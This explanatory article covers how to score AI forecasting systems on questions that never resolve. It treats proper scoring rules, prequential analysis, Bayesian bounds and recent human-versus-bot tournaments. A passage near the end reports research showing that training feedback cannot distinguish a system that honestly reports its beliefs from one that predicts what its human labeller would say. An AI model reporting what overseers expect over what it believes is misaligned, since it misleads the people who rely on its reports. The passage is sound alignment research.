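# Scoring AI predictions about questions that never fully resolve

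## Questions without a final answer, and how forecasts are normally scored

Forecast evaluation means grading predictions against what later happened. A forecaster gives a probability that an event will occur by a stated date, and a formula then turns the probability and the outcome into a score. Meteorologists have graded weather forecasts this way since the 1950s, and researchers now use the same procedure to rank AI systems that forecast elections, company results and economic data. The procedure depends on *resolution*, the moment when a stated rule fixes a question's answer and forecasts on it can be scored.

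Some questions never resolve. One example is whether more than a quarter of the US population had caught the coronavirus by 31 March 2021. The question has a true answer, but nobody will ever see it, because nobody tested everyone. Health authorities had confirmed roughly 30 million cases by then, about 9% of the population. Many infected people never took a test, so estimates of the total rely on antibody surveys, death records and models, and the estimates differ. An AI system could give a sensible probability that the share was above a quarter, and revise it sensibly with each new survey, but nobody could mark it right or wrong. The number of infections is a *hidden quantity*, meaning a fact that the question is about but that people can know only through indirect evidence.

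### Ways a question can fail to resolve

The pandemic also produced a version of this question that seemed to have an answer. A public forecasting dashboard asked how many cases and deaths would be "reported/estimated" as of 31 March 2021, with Johns Hopkins University as the source. The wording was clear enough at first, but limited testing then opened a wide gap between reported and estimated totals, and forecasters spent part of their effort guessing which number would count. Economic statistics have a similar problem. A statistics office publishes a first figure for quarterly growth within weeks and revises it for years. If a question asks whether growth exceeded 2%, the first release might give 2.1% and a revision a year later 1.8%. A forecaster who gave 30% would then look poor at first and good a year later, only because the figure was revised.

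Scoring can depend on a question having a deadline. The *Scores FAQ* from Metaculus, a platform that runs forecasting tournaments for people and bots, includes the example "Will a new human land on the Moon before 2030?" This question can resolve Yes on any day before 2030, but it can resolve No only once 2030 arrives. Under a careless scoring system, a forecaster could exploit this by predicting close to 100% at the start, since any early resolution has to be a Yes, and lowering the prediction later. Metaculus prevents this by averaging each score over the question's whole scheduled life and entering zeros for the time after an early Yes. Without "before 2030", the question could still resolve Yes but never No, and it would have no scheduled life to average over. A forecaster who doubts that the landing will ever happen could therefore never get credit for being right.

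Vague concepts cause another problem, because people can have all the facts and still disagree about the answer. Sempere, in *Hurdles of using forecasting as a tool for making sense of AI progress*, mentions a fellow forecaster who knows of at least five ways to define "human-level AGI" (artificial general intelligence, roughly a machine that can do any mental work a person can). Whether "AI will go well" depends on whether one compares the outcome with human extinction or with the best future humanity could have had. Even "computing power per dollar" is ambiguous, because the count of operations varies with numerical precision and with whether a multiply-and-add is one operation or two.

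Tight wording makes a question easier to settle, but it can make the answer less informative. In the original Good Judgment tournament, a question about violent confrontation between China and its neighbours used a fatal incident as its test. A Chinese fisherman met that test by stabbing a South Korean coast guard officer. The rule gave a clear answer, but the answer had little to do with the military tension that the question was meant to track.

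Better wording doesn't make causal claims scorable. Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, separates two questions that sound alike. One is how likely a bad economy is in 2027 if the Democrats win the 2026 election. This question is conditional, and a forecast can be scored if the Democrats win. The other, "Does voting for Democrats hurt the economy?", is causal. It can't be scored this way because each election happens only once, and nobody can observe the economy that would have followed the other result.

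The conditional question also can't replace the causal one. Suppose there is a 50% chance of a downturn before the election. In a downturn, the Democrats win 80% of the time and the economy is bad the next year with probability 60%, whoever wins. Without a downturn, those figures are 30% and 20%. The economy then turns out bad after 49% of Democratic wins and 29% of Republican ones, even though the winner has no effect on it. Alexander reports that the Forecasting Research Institute, a group that studies forecasting accuracy, is approaching the problem through *Freeciv*, a strategy game. The researchers can reload a saved game, change one thing and watch what follows, which lets them measure causal effects directly, but only inside the game.

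Other outcomes are far in the future. In 2022 the institute gathered 169 people for a tournament on long-term risks from AI, climate change, nuclear war and pandemics. Some were subject experts and some were superforecasters, meaning people with proven forecasting records. The institute later graded them in *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, using 38 near-term questions that had resolved by mid-2025, and found the two groups about equally accurate overall. The forecasts about later decades can't be graded yet. Waiting won't help with some of them because, as Sempere points out, a question about whether AI will permanently disempower humanity resolves only when it is too late to act on the answer.

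### Scoring when the answer does arrive

When a question does resolve, the mathematics of scoring is well settled. Suppose *q* is the stated probability of yes, and the outcome *y* is 1 for yes and 0 for no. The *Brier score* is the squared difference between them, (*q* − *y*)². *Log loss*, measured in nats, is minus the natural logarithm of the probability given to what happened, which is −ln *q* after a yes and −ln(1 − *q*) after a no. Lower is better for both.

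A forecast of 0.7 therefore gets a Brier score of 0.09 if the answer is yes and 0.49 if it is no. Its log loss is 0.357 after a yes and 1.204 after a no.

Both formulas are *proper scoring rules*, meaning a forecaster expects to score best by reporting its real belief. For example, a forecaster might believe yes has a 70% chance but consider reporting a different number. The expected columns below use that belief to weight the outcomes, with 0.7 for yes and 0.3 for no.

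| Stated probability | Brier if yes | Brier if no | Expected Brier | Log loss if yes | Log loss if no | Expected log loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.693 | 0.693 | 0.693 |
| 0.7 | 0.09 | 0.49 | 0.21 | 0.357 | 1.204 | 0.611 |
| 0.9 | 0.01 | 0.81 | 0.25 | 0.105 | 2.303 | 0.765 |
| 1.0 | 0 | 1 | 0.30 | 0 | infinite | infinite |

Stating 0.9 improves the score if the answer is yes, which it usually will be, but if the answer is no, the loss is large enough to make the expected score worse. Misreporting any belief *p* has the same effect. If the forecaster states *q*, the expected Brier score is *p*(1 − *p*) + (*q* − *p*)². The first term reflects the forecaster's own uncertainty and doesn't depend on *q*. The second penalizes misreporting and is zero only when *q* equals *p*. For log loss, the slope of the expected score with respect to *q* is −*p*/*q* + (1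 − *p*)/(1 − *q*), which is zero only at *q* = *p*.

Some reasonable-looking formulas don't behave like this. The statistician Cosma Shalizi's notebook *Proper Scoring Rules* (2026) gives the absolute gap between *q* and *y* as a counterexample. Under that rule, our forecaster expects a loss of 0.42 from reporting an honest 0.7 but only 0.30 from reporting 1. An AI system trained to minimise this loss would learn to round every belief to 0 or 1.

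The two proper rules penalize confident mistakes differently. A Brier score can't exceed 1, whereas log loss has no upper limit. Metaculus gives the example of a forecaster who moves from 99% to 99.9%, which improves log loss by 0.009 if the forecast is right but adds a penalty of 2.3 if it is wrong. Under the Brier score, the same move adds only 0.018 if wrong. Log loss therefore suits an evaluator who cares whether a system can tell a rare event from an impossible one, but a single overconfident mistake can dominate a whole set of results.

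The scoring rules above all need a value for *y*, and they reward honest forecasts only of the value the evaluator records. In the growth example, the forecaster who gave 30% gets a Brier score of 0.49 on the first release and 0.09 on the revision. If the evaluator has announced that the first release counts, the best forecast is the probability that the *first release* exceeds 2%, whatever the forecaster believes about the economy.

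When only one answer is missing and it will come soon, an evaluator can calculate the score both ways. Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' predictions, did this the day after the US midterm elections in *Superforecasters Outscored Polymarket on the 2026 Senate Races* (2026). Across 16 races, its forecasters had an average Brier score of 0.086, against 0.101 for prices on the prediction market Polymarket, assuming the Democrat would win the uncalled race in Alaska. If the Republican won, the scores would be 0.108 and 0.130. The forecasters did better than Polymarket in both cases, but changing the result of that one race moved both averages by more than the original gap between them. If a quantity stays hidden, the evaluator never learns which set of scores is correct.

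A proper scoring rule favours the honest forecaster on average, but for rare events the average can take a lifetime to show. Sempere imagines a world with a 2% chance each year of a pandemic or some other large catastrophe, or about one every 50 years. Suppose one forecaster states 2% every year, which is exactly right, and another states 0.1%. Each year without a catastrophe adds about 0.020 nats to the first forecaster's loss and 0.001 to the second's. There is a 55% chance of 30 such years in a row, after which the worse forecaster leads by 0.58 nats. A pandemic would then add 3.9 nats to the first forecaster's loss and 6.9 to the second's, which would reverse the ranking.

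### AI forecasters on questions that do resolve

These difficulties used to concern mainly people who study long-range human judgment. They are more pressing now because AI systems have nearly caught up with the best human forecasters on questions that resolve within weeks or months, so there is less left to learn by scoring them on those questions.

FutureEval is a series of tournaments between bots and experienced human forecasters, whom Metaculus calls Pros. According to Metaculus's analysis of the spring 2026 round, 173 bots forecast 297 questions, such as how many vehicles Tesla would deliver in the first quarter. Ten Pros answered 99 of the same questions, and Metaculus hid their forecasts so that the bots could not copy them. It chose a team of ten bots by their results on the questions the Pros had not answered, because choosing and scoring bots on the same questions would have rewarded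 luck. It then combined each team's forecasts, using the median for yes-or-no questions, and compared the two teams question by question.

*FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that the ten Pros beat the ten-bot team by 0.26 points per question in the summer round. The two-sided p-value was 0.935, meaning that if the teams were equally good, chance alone would produce a gap at least that large about 94 times in 100. The bot team's earlier scores against the Pros were −11.3 and −8.9 in the last two quarters of 2024, −17.7 and −20.03 in the first two of 2025, and −1.25 in spring 2026.

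Metaculus bases these points on the log score, multiplied by 100, so they can be converted into probabilities. If the Pros gave 70% to the actual outcome of a yes-or-no question, a 20-point deficit corresponds to the bots giving it 57%, and a 0.26-point deficit corresponds to 69.8%.

The best individual people still outperform the bots. Wilson found that four of the ten Pros outscored every bot, and that Pros held six of the first ten places, down from nine in the spring. The choice of bots also matters, since a team of all 274 lost to the Pros by 12.08 points. Failing to detect a gap is also weaker evidence than demonstrating a tie. In the spring round, the 95% confidence interval ran from −4.87 to 2.37, which on the same 70% question corresponds to bot forecasts from about 67% to about 72%. That round had 99 questions with clean answers, and an evaluator whose questions rarely resolve will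 have much less evidence.

The other main comparison is ForecastBench, a benchmark run by the Forecasting Research Institute. It combines "dataset" questions, which software generates from databases, with "market" questions, which come from prediction platforms. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, describes its scale as a Brier score adjusted for difficulty, on which 100% is perfect and 50% is an uninformed guess. In July 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute announced that *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*. The top system, from the company Cassi AI, had a one-sided p-value of 0.41 against the hypothesis that it was exactly as accurate as the superforecasters. Two entries from xAI had p-values of 0.16 and 0.15, and one from Google DeepMind had 0.14. AI systems had already matched superforecasters on dataset questions in May. In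 July, Cassi's system also ranked above the superforecasters' median on market questions, which more often call for judgment about one-off events. Forecasters see the market price before answering these questions and, according to *The copier line*, none of 527 forecasters on the benchmark has demonstrably beaten it.

Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* criticizes the human baseline. The superforecasters' answers all date from July 2024, so ForecastBench compares improving AI models with one old set of human forecasts and relies on a statistical extrapolation to cover the two years since. Those superforecasters also worked largely alone and updated very little, though discussion and updating are central to how superforecasters normally work. Good Judgment also criticizes the questions, such as whether July 2026 will be the warmest July on record, which ForecastBench counts as a market question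 even though anyone can answer it from climate data.

Good Judgment has a commercial interest in the answer, but its main point about the baseline is sound. The Forecasting Research Institute concedes that the extrapolation becomes less reliable with time. The institute planned a new superforecaster round for fall 2026, but no results had appeared by early December.

The objection does much less damage to the broader finding, because FutureEval collects new human forecasts in every round. Good Judgment itself praised Metaculus for keeping its human benchmark fresh, and added that the Pros had led in every quarterly competition "by a large margin". That description fits the rounds up to mid-2025. It doesn't fit spring or summer 2026. Some forecasters have changed their minds as well. De Neufville (2026), in *Tetlock Among the Machines*, recalls writing a year earlier that the best language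 models could not compete with the best people on social and political questions, and now thinks they are close. (He works with Preseen, a company that builds AI forecasters.)

The case for near-parity on short-range questions is fairly strong, but it covers only questions that resolve and leaves open how far it extends to distant ones. One result already suggests that skill may not transfer automatically to other kinds of questions. Alexander reports that AI systems did significantly worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones when the Forecasting Research Institute tested them around late 2025. Experts he spoke to expected gradual improvement but thought the systems still trailed top superforecasters on conditional questions.

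### What an evaluator can change

Testing an AI system on the infection question requires a compromise. The most familiar one is to replace the question with a proxy that can be resolved. For example, the evaluator can ask whether the Johns Hopkins count will pass 30 million by the end of March. This resolves cleanly, but the count depends on testing as well as infection. Several proxies together work better than one. Sempere points to work by CSET, a US think tank, that combines overlapping questions into an index of a fuzzy concept, though this takes more effort and is somewhat tedious for the forecasters.

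An evaluator can instead keep the question and change what gets scored. The system still forecasts the true number of infections, but the evaluator grades the probabilities it gives for the result of each new antibody survey. Alternatively, the evaluator can check how the system's forecasts change over time and whether its answers to related questions are consistent. Survey-based grades reflect accuracy about the true number only to the extent that the surveys do, and a system can give consistent answers that are still wrong.

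Failing that, the evaluator can look for a stand-in for the missing outcome, such as the estimate a panel of epidemiologists will give in five years. Sempere describes a chained version, in which forecasters predict what another group will say a year later, and warns that it adds layers of indirection. A proper scoring rule still works here, but it rewards the system for stating what it expects the panel to conclude, even if it has reason to think the panel will be wrong.

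## Scoring a forecaster on each new observation

The antibody surveys in the infection example form an *observation stream*, a series of dated, checkable measurements that the evaluator chooses in advance because they bear on the hidden quantity. Each survey resolves, so the usual scoring rules work on it. Under some conditions, a good score on the surveys also reflects a sound belief about the infections themselves, though the reason is less obvious. An example with eight observations shows how much of the score comes from that belief.

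### Forecast, observe, score, repeat

The method is called *prequential*, short for "predictive sequential". The statistician Philip Dawid presented it in *Present Position and Potential Developments* (1984), and his lecture slides, *Fundamentals of Prequential Analysis*, describe it as a loop. The forecaster gives a probability for the first observation, sees the result, uses it to forecast the second observation, and continues this way to the end of the series. The evaluator scores each forecast against the observation that followed it and adds up the scores.

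Under Dawid's *prequential principle*, the assessment of a forecasting system "should depend only on the forecasts it in fact delivered for that sequence". (This is the weak version of the principle; a stronger one covers significance tests.) The evaluator uses only the forecasts that the system issued and the outcomes that occurred, ignoring the theory behind the forecasts and what the system would have forecast if events had gone differently.

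*Prequential probability* (Dawid and Vovk, 1999) describes a natural-looking measure that breaks the principle by depending on those hypothetical forecasts. It compares the outcomes with the probabilities that a forecaster's fixed updating rule implied before the series began. The starting probability for the 50th observation, for example, averages over everything that might happen in the first 49. Two forecasters could therefore issue identical forecasts at every step and receive different grades, because their rules would have responded differently to outcomes that never occurred. An evaluator could check how a language model would have responded by running it again on invented histories. The results may help explain how the model works, but under the principle they should not affect its score.

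The loop also stops an observation from helping to forecast itself. In cross-validation, a common alternative, a statistician hides part of the data, fits a model to the rest, then repeats this with a different part hidden. The third and seventh observations may then help predict each other. Dawid's tutorial *Prequential Analysis* points out that this can't happen when every forecast uses only the past. It can still happen in a *backtest*, a test on past questions, if the AI system's training data include events from after the forecast date.

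Under this principle, a system that reaches good forecasts by bad reasoning gets full credit for them. The evaluator's only protection is a record long enough that the system can't keep doing well by luck.

### Adding up log losses

Suppose there are *n* observations, and *q*₁ is the probability the forecaster gave to the first result, *q*₂ the probability it gave to the second, and so on. The *sequential log loss* is the sum of the separate log losses. Because logarithms turn products into sums, it can take two forms:

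*L* = −ln *q*₁ − ln *q*₂ − … − ln *q*ₙ = −ln(*q*₁ × *q*₂ × … × *q*ₙ)

The product in the second form is the probability that the forecaster assigned to the whole series of results, and sequential log loss is minus the logarithm of that probability. By the chain rule of probability, the chance of two events is the chance of the first times the chance of the second given the first, and the same holds for longer series. The forecasts can be multiplied this way because each one already takes the earlier results into account.

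Total log loss depends only on the probability a forecaster gave to the whole sequence of observations, but the total Brier score also depends on how that probability was split among them. For example, two forecasters might predict two events that both happen. The first gave them probabilities of 0.9 and 0.4, and the second gave 0.6 to each. Both gave the pair a probability of 0.36, so both have a total log loss of 1.02 nats. Their Brier totals are 0.37 and 0.32. The second forecaster's total is lower, and so better, only because its errors were more evenly spread.

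A summed Brier score still rewards honest forecasts. *Probabilistic Forecasting with Generative Networks via Scoring Rule Minimization* (2021) proves that adding up any proper score over one-step forecasts gives a proper score for the series. But the gap between two Brier totals, unlike the gap between two log loss totals, doesn't measure how much more probable one forecaster made the data. *Calibration Scoring Rules for Practical Prediction Training* (2018), a guide to scoring forecasting exercises, describes this advantage of log loss more simply by noting that predicting A and then B earns the same score as predicting both together.

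Only a logarithmic score treats a forecast made in two steps the same as one made all at once. Suppose *s*(*r*) is the score for an outcome that had probability *r*. For two steps with probabilities *r* and *t* to score the same as a single forecast of *rt*, *s*(*rt*) must equal *s*(*r*) + *s*(*t*), give or take a constant. *Entropy-Regularized Inference* (2025) proves that continuous functions satisfying this equation are logarithms, up to a choice of scale and starting point.

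### Scoring belief in something nobody observes

Suppose a funding agency backs a series of projects that use a new research method. The projects succeed 60% of the time if the method works and 40% of the time if it doesn't. Nobody will ever announce whether the method works, but everyone can see which projects succeed. Forecaster A gives a probability of 0.8 that the method works, and forecaster B gives 0.3.

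Neither belief can be scored directly, but each implies a forecast. A's probability that the first project succeeds is 0.8 × 0.6 + 0.2 × 0.4, or 0.56. B's is 0.3 × 0.6 + 0.7 × 0.4, or 0.46. A 50-point disagreement about the method becomes a 10-point disagreement about the project, because a project often fails even when the method works.

The first project succeeds. Both forecasters update by Bayes' rule, which multiplies the probability of each hypothesis by the probability of the result under that hypothesis, then rescales the products so that they add up to 1. A's belief in the 60% hypothesis rises to 0.48/0.56, or 0.857, and B's rises to 0.18/0.46, or 0.391. They use these new beliefs to forecast the second project. The table shows their progress through eight projects, six of which succeed.

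| Project | Result | A's forecast of success | A's log loss | B's forecast of success | B's log loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Success | 0.560 | 0.580 | 0.460 | 0.777 |
| 2 | Success | 0.571 | 0.560 | 0.478 | 0.738 |
| 3 | Failure | 0.580 | 0.868 | 0.498 | 0.690 |
| 4 | Success | 0.571 | 0.560 | 0.478 | 0.738 |
| 5 | Success | 0.580 | 0.545 | 0.498 | 0.697 |
| 6 | Success | 0.586 | 0.534 | 0.518 | 0.657 |
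| 7 | Failure | 0.591 | 0.893 | 0.537 | 0.770 |
| 8 | Success | 0.586 | 0.534 | 0.518 | 0.657 |
| Total | | | 5.07 | | 5.72 |

A finishes 0.65 nats ahead. By then A's belief in the 60% hypothesis has reached 0.953 and B's has reached 0.685.

The chain rule gives the same total losses without the table. The 60% hypothesis gives this series a probability of 0.6⁶ × 0.4², or 0.00746, and the 40% hypothesis gives it 0.4⁶ × 0.6², or 0.00147. The average of these, weighted by A's starting beliefs, is 0.00627, and A's total loss is minus the logarithm of that, or 5.07. The same calculation for B gives a probability of 0.00327 and a total loss of 5.72. The order of the successes and failures changes the individual losses but not the totals.

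A's lead is the logarithm of the ratio between those two probabilities, which the statistician I. J. Good called the weight of evidence. Dawid and Vovk also describe it as a bet. A starts with £1 and bets on each project at odds B considers fair. Each result multiplies A's money by A's probability for that result divided by B's. After eight projects A has £1.92, and the logarithm of 1.92 is 0.65. If B's probabilities were the true ones, A could not expect to make a profit. A scoring rule is strictly proper if any dishonest report has a worse expected score. Polson, Sokolov and Zantedeschi (2026), in *Bayes, E-values, and Testing*, prove that log loss is the only strictly proper rule whose scores convert into fair bets like this, which is why significance tests for forecasters often build on it.

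### How the lead compares with a clean resolution

If the agency announced that the method works, an evaluator could score the original beliefs directly. A's log loss would be −ln 0.8, or 0.22, and B's would be −ln 0.3, or 1.20. A would lead by ln(0.8/0.3), or 0.98 nats. A gained about two-thirds of that lead from eight projects, without any announcement.

The remaining third is exactly the disagreement that the two forecasters still have. To see why, let *w* be a forecaster's starting probability for the 60% hypothesis and *w*′ its probability at the end. Let *P* be the probability it gave to the whole series, and *h* the probability that the 60% hypothesis gives to the series. Bayes' rule says that *w*′ = *wh*/*P*. Rearranging this gives *P* = *wh*/*w*′, so the forecaster's total loss is

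*L* = −ln *P* = −ln *w* − ln *h* + ln *w*′

A and B agree about what the hypothesis predicts, so *h* is the same for both and cancels when we subtract A's loss from B's:

A's lead = ln(*w*_A/*w*_B) − ln(*w*′_A/*w*′_B)

In the example, the first term is ln(0.8/0.3), or 0.98, and the second is ln(0.953/0.685), or 0.33. The difference is the 0.65 from the table.

The first term is the lead A would have if the question resolved cleanly. The second shrinks as the forecasters come to agree. If the 60% hypothesis is true and the data keep distinguishing it from its rival, both forecasters' final beliefs in it approach 1, so the second term approaches zero and A's lead approaches 0.98. B's early doubt lowers its score gradually, through slightly worse forecasts, until the evidence persuades it.

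The equation doesn't depend on which hypothesis is true. For the 40% hypothesis, it gives ln(0.2/0.7) − ln(0.047/0.315), which is again 0.65. The truth only determines which belief eventually approaches 1. If the method doesn't work, A's lead approaches ln(0.2/0.7), or −1.25, so B ends up ahead by the same margin as if the question had resolved cleanly.

Convergence can be slow. In this example the forecasters' beliefs depend only on the number of successes minus the number of failures, so 12 successes in 20 projects would produce the same lead as 6 in 8. If successes arrive at exactly the 60% rate, A's lead is 0.37 nats after 10 projects, 0.65 after 20, 0.95 after 50 and 0.98 after 100. Real results also vary around that rate. Even if the method works, there is a 17% chance that three or fewer of the first eight projects succeed, which puts B ahead, and a 23% chance that exactly four succeed,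 which leaves the two tied.

Observations distinguish two hypotheses faster when the hypotheses' predictions differ more. The standard measure of this difference is the *Kullback–Leibler divergence*, the average extra log loss from using one set of probabilities when another is correct. For success rates of 60% and 40%, it is 0.081 nats per project. Polson and colleagues simulated a slightly harder problem, distinguishing a success rate of 65% from one of 50%, where the divergence is 0.046. On average, it took 53 observations before the data were ten times as probable under the true rate as under the other, and 103.5 before they were a hundred times as probable. The standard deviations were 47 and 66 observations, so some runs took far longer. At one observation a year, reaching even the first threshold would take 53 years on average, so an evaluator needs observations that arrive often or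 distinguish the hypotheses sharply.

### What it costs to spread belief over several hypotheses

A forecaster certain of the 60% hypothesis would have lost 4.90 nats on the eight projects. Forecaster A lost 0.17 nats more, and forecaster B lost 0.82 nats more. This extra loss has a limit that depends only on the forecaster's starting beliefs.

A and B are both using a *Bayesian mixture*, a weighted average of what several hypotheses predict. The mixture's probability for the whole series is the sum, over the hypotheses, of each one's weight times the probability it gives to the series. That sum can't be smaller than any one of its parts. If a hypothesis has starting weight *w* and gives the series probability *h*, the mixture gives the series at least *wh*. Taking logarithms, as *Memory-Based Meta-Learning on Non-Stationary Distributions* (2023) does in its version of the proof, gives

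loss of the mixture ≤ loss of the hypothesis + ln(1/*w*)

A can therefore trail the 60% hypothesis by at most ln(1/0.8), or 0.22 nats, and B by at most ln(1/0.3), or 1.20 nats. This holds for every possible series, however long, even if none of the hypotheses is true. A forecaster that spreads its belief evenly over a thousand hypotheses can trail the best of them by at most 6.9 nats, which is 0.007 nats per observation over a thousand observations. If it gives a hypothesis zero weight, there is no limit to how far it can trail that hypothesis, because ln(1/*w*) is then infinite.

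*Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Goel and colleagues, 2025) describes a problem with forecasting contests that the bound helps with. In its example, a hidden fair coin decides whether a second coin lands heads two-thirds or one-third of the time. Contestants must forecast every flip of the second coin before seeing any. An honest contestant says one-half throughout and loses 0.69 nats per flip. A contestant who gambles on two-thirds loses 0.64 per flip if the gamble is right and 0.87 if it is wrong. If two other contestants gamble, one each way, the honest one should expect to come second however the hidden coin lands. In a contest among many AI systems, the winner may just be the one that gambled correctly on an event that affects many of the questions, such as an election.

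Updating after each flip removes most of the gambler's advantage. Over 100 flips, a correct gamble beats a fixed forecast of one-half by 5.7 nats on average. A forecaster who starts with a weight of one-half on each possibility and updates after each flip can trail the correct gambler by at most ln 2, or 0.69 nats. If the gamble is wrong, the gambler finishes at least 22 nats behind the updating forecaster on average. A correct gambler still tends to come first, so an evaluator should look at the size of the lead as well as the ranking.

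*Measuring in-context algorithmic reasoning in language models against an exact Bayes-optimal reference* (Ozelim and Zenil, 2026) applies the bound directly to language models. In one of its tasks, a hidden program produces a string of 0s and 1s. The researchers revealed the string one symbol at a time and recorded the probability that the model gave to a 0, a 1 or the end of the string. The true program is deterministic, so it has no loss. A mixture that gave the true program a starting weight of *w* could therefore lose at most log₂(1/*w*) bits over the whole string, where a bit is 0.69 nats. The models lost more than 10 bits in 86.7% of 23,998 runs. A Bayesian mixture that lost that much must have given the true program a starting weight of less than 1/1,024.

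The strings were too short for this result to be conclusive. A forecaster who always gave each of the three symbols a probability of one-third would lose 14.3 bits over nine positions. Ozelim and Zenil acknowledge that, with strings ending by the ninth position, they can't rule out that a model started with a very small weight on the truth and would eventually learn. Only a longer series would show whether the losses level off.

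Their other results suggest that picking the right answer and giving good probabilities are separate skills. The researchers enumerated 86 million programs, which let them calculate exactly what a Bayesian with a particular starting belief should forecast. The models they tested answered up to 92% of queries correctly. Yet in 45 of the 46 cases where the researchers could read a model's probabilities, those probabilities were further from the exact Bayesian forecasts than simply giving one-third to each symbol. As evidence arrived, models also lost one previously correct answer for every two they gained, compared with one in nine for the exact calculation. The prompts didn't specify what kind of machine ran the programs or which programs were more likely, so some of this gap may come from reasonable but different starting beliefs.

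### When forecasters disagree about what a hypothesis predicts

The proof that A's lead tends to 0.98 assumed that A and B are perfect Bayesians who learn only from the projects. Language models meet neither assumption. *LLMs are Bayesian, In Expectation, Not in Realization* (2025) distinguishes obeying Bayesian rules in every case from having a loss close to a Bayesian forecaster's on average. A model may change its forecast when someone reorders examples whose order should not matter, and still have a low total loss. Its sequential log loss is still a fair measure of how well it predicts, but its stated belief about the method may be unrelated to its forecasts. In our example, a system could state a belief of 0.8, which implies a forecast of 0.56 for the first project, and then forecast 0.46.

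A real forecaster also learns from other sources between observations. *The diachronic Bayesian* (Vovk, 2024) gives the example of a weather service, which learns much more overnight than whether it rained the day before. One-step scoring still works, although it can miss faults in forecasts several steps ahead. But the total score reflects both the forecaster's original belief and what it learned elsewhere, and the evaluator can't separate the two from the total alone.

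A more serious problem arises when forecasters disagree about the link between the hypothesis and the data. The probability *h* canceled in the proof because A and B agreed that a working method succeeds 60% of the time. If they disagree, A's lead includes an additional term, ln(*h*_A/*h*_B), which can keep growing.

For example, suppose forecaster C gives only a 0.3 chance that the method works, but thinks that a working method would succeed 70% of the time. Suppose the method does work and the true rate is 70%. A clean resolution would put A ahead of C by 0.98 nats, since A was much more confident that the method works. On the observation stream, however, A assumes a success rate of 60% instead of the correct 70%, so A scores about 0.022 nats per project below C on average. C catches up after roughly 45 projects, and its lead then keeps growing. This happens because being right about the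 hidden quantity adds only a fixed total to a forecaster's score, which is eventually outweighed by the gain on every observation from being right about the link.

The link can also be wrong for everyone. If projects actually succeed 55% of the time, neither hypothesis is true, but 60% is closer than 40%. Polson and colleagues show that the evidence then increasingly favours whichever hypothesis has the smaller Kullback–Leibler divergence from the real process. A and B would both become almost certain of the 60% hypothesis, and A's lead would tend to 0.98, just as if that hypothesis were true, so the lead would not reveal the mistake.

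A badly chosen stream rewards the wrong skill. Suppose an evaluator scores beliefs about total coronavirus infections using the number of cases reported each day. Laboratories often report fewer cases at weekends, so a system that has learned the weekly pattern will forecast those numbers better. If knowing the pattern improves its score by 0.02 nats a day, then in 49 days it will cancel the 0.98-nat lead of a system with a better belief about infections. After a year, the ranking would mostly show which system knew more about laboratory schedules.

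An evaluator who wants to score only the belief can ask each system for its probability of the hypothesis, then use a single model to turn those probabilities into forecasts for the observations. The extra term disappears, because *h* is the same for everyone. But the scores no longer measure whether the systems understand the link between the hypothesis and the observations, and they are only as good as the evaluator's model.

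### Hypotheses that predict the same data

No scoring formula can separate two hypotheses that give the same probability to every observation. Statisticians call this a failure of *identifiability*.

Suppose a 60% success rate could also occur because the method is useless but reviewers use it only on easy projects. Forecaster D gives a probability of 0.7 to "the method works", 0.1 to "the reviewers choose easy projects" and 0.2 to the 40% hypothesis. Forecaster E swaps the first two numbers. D and E disagree sharply about the method, but both give a total probability of 0.8 to a 60% success rate, so they make the same forecasts as A at every step and lose the same 5.07 nats.

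If someone established that the method works, D would lead E by ln(0.7/0.1), or 1.95 nats. On the observation stream, D's lead stays at zero. The lead equation still holds, and its two terms cancel because the probability D assigns to the method working stays seven times E's, no matter how many projects they see. More data can make both forecasters certain that the success rate is 60% without changing their disagreement about the reason.

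Hutter shows in *Convergence and Loss Bounds for Bayesian Sequence Prediction* that a Bayesian mixture's forecasts converge to those of the true process if that process is among its hypotheses. Dawid's slides include a related result, that two computable forecasters must eventually agree if both remain well calibrated on every computable selection of the same observations. Both results are about forecasts converging, and forecasters can agree on all future observations while disagreeing about what causes them.

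Dawid also gives an example with continuous measurements, which can be pictured as a series of opinion polls. Suppose all the pollsters share an error, perhaps because the same kind of voter refuses to talk to any of them. The shared error has a standard deviation of 3 percentage points, and each poll adds an independent error with a standard deviation of 2 points. As polls accumulate, their average settles at the true level of support plus the shared error. A forecaster that uses this average will eventually predict the next poll about as well as possible, typically missing by 2 points. But its estimate of true support will still typically be off by 3 points, and further polls from the same pollsters won't improve it.

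Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, prove a similar limit for the feedback used to train AI systems. One of their examples is a system that learns to judge whether code is correct from a human engineer's labels. Suppose every label in training is right, but the engineer would miss some subtle bugs in harder code. The system might learn to report whether it believes the code is correct, or it might learn to predict what the engineer would say. Both kinds of system behave identically on the training examples, so feedback on that behaviour can't favour one over the other, and training may produce either. They differ only on the harder code, where the engineer's labels are unreliable.

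The theorem shows that the dishonest system is possible, but not how likely it is. It also assumes that the training method does not favour one system over another that performs equally well. Developers might avoid the dishonest system by examining a system's internal workings or by using a training method that happens to favour honest reporting, but an evaluator who sees only forecasts and outcomes can do neither.

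Some researchers want to train systems to assign probabilities to statements whose truth nobody ever observes. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (2026) describes one such design, Scientist AI, which is meant to give each statement the probability that follows from the observed data by Bayes' rule. This is a sensible target, but reaching it wouldn't settle the dispute between D and E, because both already apply Bayes' rule perfectly and differ only in their starting beliefs.

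The remedy is to find observations for which the rival hypotheses predict different results. The funding agency could use a lottery to decide which projects adopt the new method and then track both groups. Any preference for easy projects would raise the success rate equally in both groups, while a working method would raise it only in the group that adopted it. D and E would then issue different forecasts, and the one with the better belief about the method could start to outscore the other.

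## Scoring against noisy, revised or partial observations

In the funding example, everyone could see which projects succeeded, but many real records are less reliable. Antibody tests miss some infections, statistics offices revise their figures, and a question about when something will happen can stay open for years. An evaluator can still score forecasts against such records, but the scoring has to account for their errors and gaps.

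### How wrong labels change the best forecast

Suppose an evaluator grades yes-or-no questions with labels that are wrong 10% of the time, whatever the truth is. A forecaster believes that a claim has a 90% chance of being true. The label will be yes if the claim is true and the label is right, or if the claim is false and the label is wrong. The probability of a yes label is therefore

0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82

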